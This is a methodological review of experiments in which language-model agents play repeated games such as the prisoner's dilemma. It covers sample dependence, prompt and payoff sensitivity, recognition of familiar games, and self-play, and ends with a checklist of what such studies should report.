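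Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play 10,000 ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, each model against a copy of itself. At the standard payoffs, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 80.9 percent of its 4,000 decisions. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers drew whole games at random from their data, with replacement, and recomputed the rate 1,500 times, which gave an interval of 77 to 85 percent. If the decisions had been independent, the interval would have been about 80 to 82 percent. The 4,000 decisions therefore gave about as much precision as 370 independent ones, partly because the games differed in language and in the personality the prompt assigned.

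The simplest remedy is to reduce each game to one number and compare games, but the number of games then limits what a test can show. Liu and colleagues and Tewolde and colleagues ran each setting three times. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in only two of these does every run in one group score higher than every run in the other. The smallest p-value a two-sided rank test can give is therefore 0.10. With four runs per setting, it is about 0.03. Repeats at temperature 0 may be nearly identical, so ten of them can amount to a single observation.

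### Averaging over opposite outcomes

In the games of Han and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 41.5 percent of all decisions and Qwen3 235B in 43.5 percent, but the two models behaved very differently. Claude made the same choice in all ten rounds in 8.6 percent of cases, and Qwen3 did so in 60.4 percent. Qwen3's average combines agents that cooperated 7.2 percent of the time with agents that cooperated 79.8 percent of the time, depending on the assigned personality.

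Averaging across models also hides how much individual models change. Over the ten payoff scales in this study, a single model's cooperation rate varied by 24.9 points on average, but the five-model average varied by only 15.4. Six of the ten pairs of models tended to move in opposite directions, so their changes partly cancelled out.

Mixing different types of agents can also distort statistics on how players react to the past. If half of all agents always cooperate and half always defect, each agent's last move perfectly predicts its next one, even though no agent reacts to anything. Han and colleagues found that in all five models an agent's next move depended more on its own last move than on its partner's. Their estimates pool agents with different assigned personalities, so part of this finding may come from the mixture.

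Plotting one point per game reveals the problem, as does reporting the shares of games with nearly complete cooperation and with nearly complete defection. In groups, the spread within each round also matters, because averages hid the herding in the routing experiment.

### Features that should not matter

Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves a game's incentives unchanged, because the gain from defecting and the loss from retaliation grow in the same proportion. In theory, then, behavior should not change. Han and colleagues tested this with ten scales, from 0.01 to 1,000 times the standard payoffs. They combined each scale with each of five languages and four pairings of "cooperative" and "selfish" personas, and ran ten games for each combination.

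The payoffs were penalties to minimise. In the table, the persona effect is the cooperation rate of agents told they are cooperative minus that of agents told they are selfish, in percentage points.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across scales | Persona effect, scales up to 0.1 | Persona effect, larger scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% and 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% and 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
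| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% and 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% and 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% and 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

When no penalty was larger than 1, every model cooperated more if the prompt called it selfish. Qwen3 and Grok did so at every scale. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation, and Han and colleagues suggest that these two models took "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police.

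The scale effect appeared in round 1, before there was any record of past rounds, so the record cannot have started it. Grok's first-round cooperation varied by 76 points across the scales.

Grok's cooperation varied by 85.5 points across the scales in English and by 38.1 in Chinese. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then mistakenly told the agent to maximise its reward, so the comparison between languages also includes the effect of that error.

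The prompts came from FAIRGAME, a program for running such games. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had used it in *FAIRGAME* to test four older models in the same five languages, and found that cooperation depended on both language and persona. A follow-up, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties when it played in Vietnamese at one tenth of the standard scale. This is hard to confirm from the moves, because two players who understand the game and defect also collect high penalties. The paper also prints the matrix for that scale with two entries swapped. If the program used that version, the game was no longer a dilemma. Comprehension questions like those of Fontana and colleagues would have shown whether the model understood the penalties.

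Changing only the form of a prompt often has little effect, but some changes have very large ones. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open models, changing one feature of the prompt at a time. Changes to the content, such as a new persona, shifted behavior significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons, while changes to the form alone, such as the layout, did so in 8 of 71. Yet listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 40. The study may have missed smaller effects because it used only ten runs per changed version.

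The order and labels of the actions should vary at random between games, since some models prefer one letter to another. The layout should vary too, because the format of a persona strongly affected GPT-5.2. Rescaling the payoffs is another easy check, since any change in behavior counts against the result.

### Games the model already knows

Textbooks and web pages discuss the prisoner's dilemma at length, so a model may answer from what it has read, regardless of the payoffs in its prompt. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), four open models played 50 rounds against copies of themselves. When the prompt called the actions Cooperate and Defect and asked for an immediate answer, the three larger models cooperated in every round of every run. Removing the game's name or rescaling the payoffs did not change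 this, but replacing the two words with neutral labels did. Akata and colleagues avoided this effect by calling the actions F and J.

Changing a game's cover story is a weak test of whether a model relies on recognizing the game. Buscemi and colleagues turned the prisoner's dilemma into a story about plane crash survivors who decide whether to hunt together. Cooperation stayed high, but the models identified the game when asked. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports a similar result for disguised board games, where performance hardly changed and the models often named the original game in their reasoning. Unchanged behavior can mean either that the model reasons from the rules or that it has recognized the original game.

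A better test changes the payoffs so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, but people still tend to reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so they should have rejected every offer below 40.

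Only one model, a small one trained to reason, rejected offers up to 37 and accepted those of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which fits how people usually play rather than the new payoffs. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points.

Bin Tareaf first had copies of the same model make the offers, but seven of the nine models never faced an offer between 30 and 40 points, the only range in which habit and calculation lead to different answers. Bin Tareaf therefore replaced the copies with a program that made a fixed series of offers.

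Randomly generated games remove familiarity. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave Qwen3.5-9B unnamed payoff matrices in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The model did well on famous games, but on the random ones the best of its four attempts came close to an equilibrium in 34 percent of games with two actions per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five. A simple rule, choosing the action with the best worst-case payoff, scored 72 percent in the two-action games.

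The test also required answers in a strict format. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave a valid answer only 8 percent of the time, so a low score does not always mean poor reasoning. Stronger models may do much better.

### Showing the numbers

Experiments also differ in how much their games look like textbook exercises. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 one-round scenarios about AI risks, each with the structure of a standard game. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defense minister and a rival each choose whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Across 15 models, the two players reached the outcome best for both in 47 percent of the prisoner's dilemma scenarios when the models read only the story.

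The researchers then added the payoffs to the story as numbers. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which mutual aggression is the worst outcome for both players, this raised the share of equilibrium choices by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share of choices that were best for the pair by 10.6. The drop was 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast moved in the opposite direction. When the researchers removed the story and left only the numbers, models chose the equilibrium action in 91 percent of the prisoner's dilemma games.

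The numbers in the payoff matrix may make the incentives clearer, or they may make the task look like an exercise with a known answer. The story also gives reasons to cooperate, such as the danger of accidental escalation, that the two players' payoffs may not fully capture. So a model that cooperates in the story and defects in the matrix is not necessarily inconsistent.

The benchmark used single rounds, so it did not test any form of record. In a repeated game, though, a record that lists payoffs shows the model the numbers again every round. Comparing records with and without payoffs would show whether this affects the model's choices.

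### Instructions that settle the outcome

Telling a model to maximise long-run reward favors cooperation when the game is likely to continue, while telling it to maximise the current round's reward favors the stage-game equilibrium, as it did in the games of Yao and colleagues. Leaving the goal out also influences the model's choices, because the model must then supply one.

Asking a model to reason can also greatly change its choices. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma games, Qwen3-8B always cooperated by default, but asking it to think step by step lowered its cooperation rate by 99 percentage points.

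In the prisoner's dilemma games of Buscemi and colleagues, agents who knew that there would be ten rounds generally received lower penalties than agents who did not, which means that they cooperated more. Backward induction predicts the opposite, that players will cooperate less when they know which round is last.

A prompt can contain the game's solution. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's prompt for the prisoner's dilemma named mutual defection as the equilibrium. When they removed this statement, no result changed, so it had not caused their smallest model to defect.

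Running the same game with two or three versions of the goal shows how much the wording affects the model's choices. An experimenter who can run only one version should at least publish the full prompt, so that readers can judge what behavior it encourages.

### Changing several parts of the record at once

Goodyear and colleagues changed several features of the record at once when they replaced a transcript with a summary, so their result cannot show which change stopped the herding. A factorial design, which runs every combination of the features, can separate their effects. The design below has four features with two versions each.

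| Feature | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| History length | Latest five rounds | All rounds |
| Content | Both players' moves | Moves and payoffs |
| Format | Table | Sentences |
| Model's earlier replies | Chosen action only | Complete, with reasoning |

Combining four features of the record, each with two versions, gives 16 kinds of record. With 30 games of each kind, the experiment has 480 games. To measure the effect of the format, the experimenter compares the 240 games with a table to the 240 with sentences. Both groups contain the other features in equal proportions, so only the format differs. The experimenter can use the same 480 games to measure the effect of each feature.

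Changing one feature at a time from a single baseline would take five versions and 150 games, but each comparison would have only 30 games per group. If most games are almost all cooperation or almost all defection, as with a correlation of 0.8 between choices in the same game, the margin of error around a difference is about 23 percentage points with 30 games per group and 8 points with 240.

A factorial design also reveals interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. Old reasoning, for example, may do little harm in a five-round record and a lot in a 40-round one. Han and colleagues crossed personas with payoff scales and found that personas had opposite effects at different scales. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the cooperative persona raised cooperation by 18 points at the standard scale but lowered it by 23 at a tenth of that scale. They would have missed this reversal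 if they had tested only the standard scale.

Another version of the experiment would replace each earlier reply with neutral text of the same length, to separate the content of the old reasoning from its length. If play also worsens with the neutral text, length is the cause.

Self-play can also enlarge or hide a small effect of the format. An experimenter can measure the effect on a single choice by writing a set of past records in advance, showing each one in all 16 forms, and asking only for the next move. These decisions are much closer to independent, which also solves most of the sample-size problem. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated artificial histories of 5 to 24 rounds in this way when they studied the models' internal activity. But a model may then read records that its own play would never have produced, so whole games are still necessary.

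These experiments need not be expensive. Han and colleagues spent less than 160 dollars on their whole study, including failed runs and a sixth model, because they used short games and mostly small models. Long transcripts and reasoning would cost far more.

### One model playing itself

Two copies of a model share the same habits, and in some games these habits look like skill. In the coordination scenarios of Cobben and colleagues, two players must pick the same option without talking. Models succeeded 85 percent of the time when both players saw the options in the usual order, and 10.5 percentage points less often when the order was random. Some of the apparent coordination came from both copies choosing the first option listed.

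Bin Tareaf found something similar in a game where 24 agents meet in pairs and try to settle on a common name from a list of ten. When each agent received the list in its own random order, the agents still agreed on a name in every run with seven of the eight models, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long.

Self-play can also overstate how well cooperation lasts. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's games, pairs of the larger models cooperated throughout, but any larger model paired with Llama 3 8B, which defected, stopped cooperating. Across Cobben and colleagues' scenarios, pairs of different models scored six points lower on average than pairs of copies, and the most cooperative models lost the most.

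Testing models against a wide range of fixed opponents shows more about how they play. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) had models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against 240 hand-coded strategies. The models did as well as or better than the best of these strategies, but adapted more slowly than people when an opponent changed its strategy during the game.

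No single model represents language models in general. In the same ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the twelve models Bin Tareaf tested had average cooperation rates ranging from 0 to 100 percent.

Some models also become unavailable, and papers do not always identify the exact version they tested. Cobben and colleagues repeated part of their benchmark five times to measure its reliability, but the providers had already withdrawn Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, so those two models' scores have no error estimate. Buscemi and colleagues used Mistral Large through a name ending in "latest", which does not identify a fixed version. They also list one of their models as GPT-4 but discuss its results as GPT-4o.

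Dated model names make experiments easier to repeat, although a provider can still retire a dated version. Using at least one open model, whose files anyone can keep, lets others repeat the experiment later. Han and colleagues moved a preview model to their appendix because nobody could be sure of getting the same version again. They also repeated the games at four payoff scales with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose name has no date, and the cooperation rates differed from the originals by 0.2 to 3.8 points.

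### Three targets that look alike

A model can play an equilibrium, play like people, or earn a high payoff, and these often require different choices. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a known end, the equilibrium is constant defection, but the pair earns the most by always cooperating. Bin Tareaf takes 20 to 50 percent cooperation as the usual range for people. A model that cooperates 35 percent of the time would therefore match people without playing the equilibrium or earning the highest joint payoff. None of the twelve models fell within the human range.

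A model that matches people in one round may not behave like them over the whole game. In the public goods game, people contribute about half of their money at first and then give less. Eight of the eleven models that Bin Tareaf could compare started close to the human level, but none was close in the last round, and seven gave more at the end than at the start.

He set the largest acceptable gap in advance, at 10 percentage points for contributions, and counted a match only if the whole 90 percent interval for the gap lay within that limit. This is stricter than counting a match whenever no significant difference appears, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

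Distance from equilibrium can also mislead. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos calculate it from how often each player chose each action. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so in equilibrium each player picks heads or tails at random with equal probability. If both players instead alternate heads and tails in step, each shows heads half of the time and the measured distance is 0, but the same player wins every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, two grim-trigger players cooperate in every round, so their distance is the largest possible, even though their cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated game.

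Equal payoffs are not a reliable sign of cooperation, because two players who always defect earn the same as each other, as do two who always cooperate. In the games of Han and colleagues, the two players earned exactly the same in 31.9 percent of pairs.

### What to report

A reader needs the following information to judge an experiment of this kind:

- The full prompt for one middle round, including the goal, any persona, the language and what the model knows about the end of the game.
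- The rule that turns past rounds into text, with the number of rounds shown and whether earlier replies stay in the prompt.
- The exact model version, the dates of the runs, the temperature and the reasoning setting.
- The number of independent games per setting, with error estimates based on whole games.
- The result of every game, or at least its distribution, alongside the average.
- The number of answers that the program could not read and what it did with them. Han and colleagues counted such answers as defections after three attempts.
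- The results with the actions relabelled and reordered, with the payoffs rescaled, and with at least one altered game in which the familiar answer is wrong.
- The opponents, including at least one that is not a copy of the model.
- The target, chosen before the first run: equilibrium, human play or payoff.
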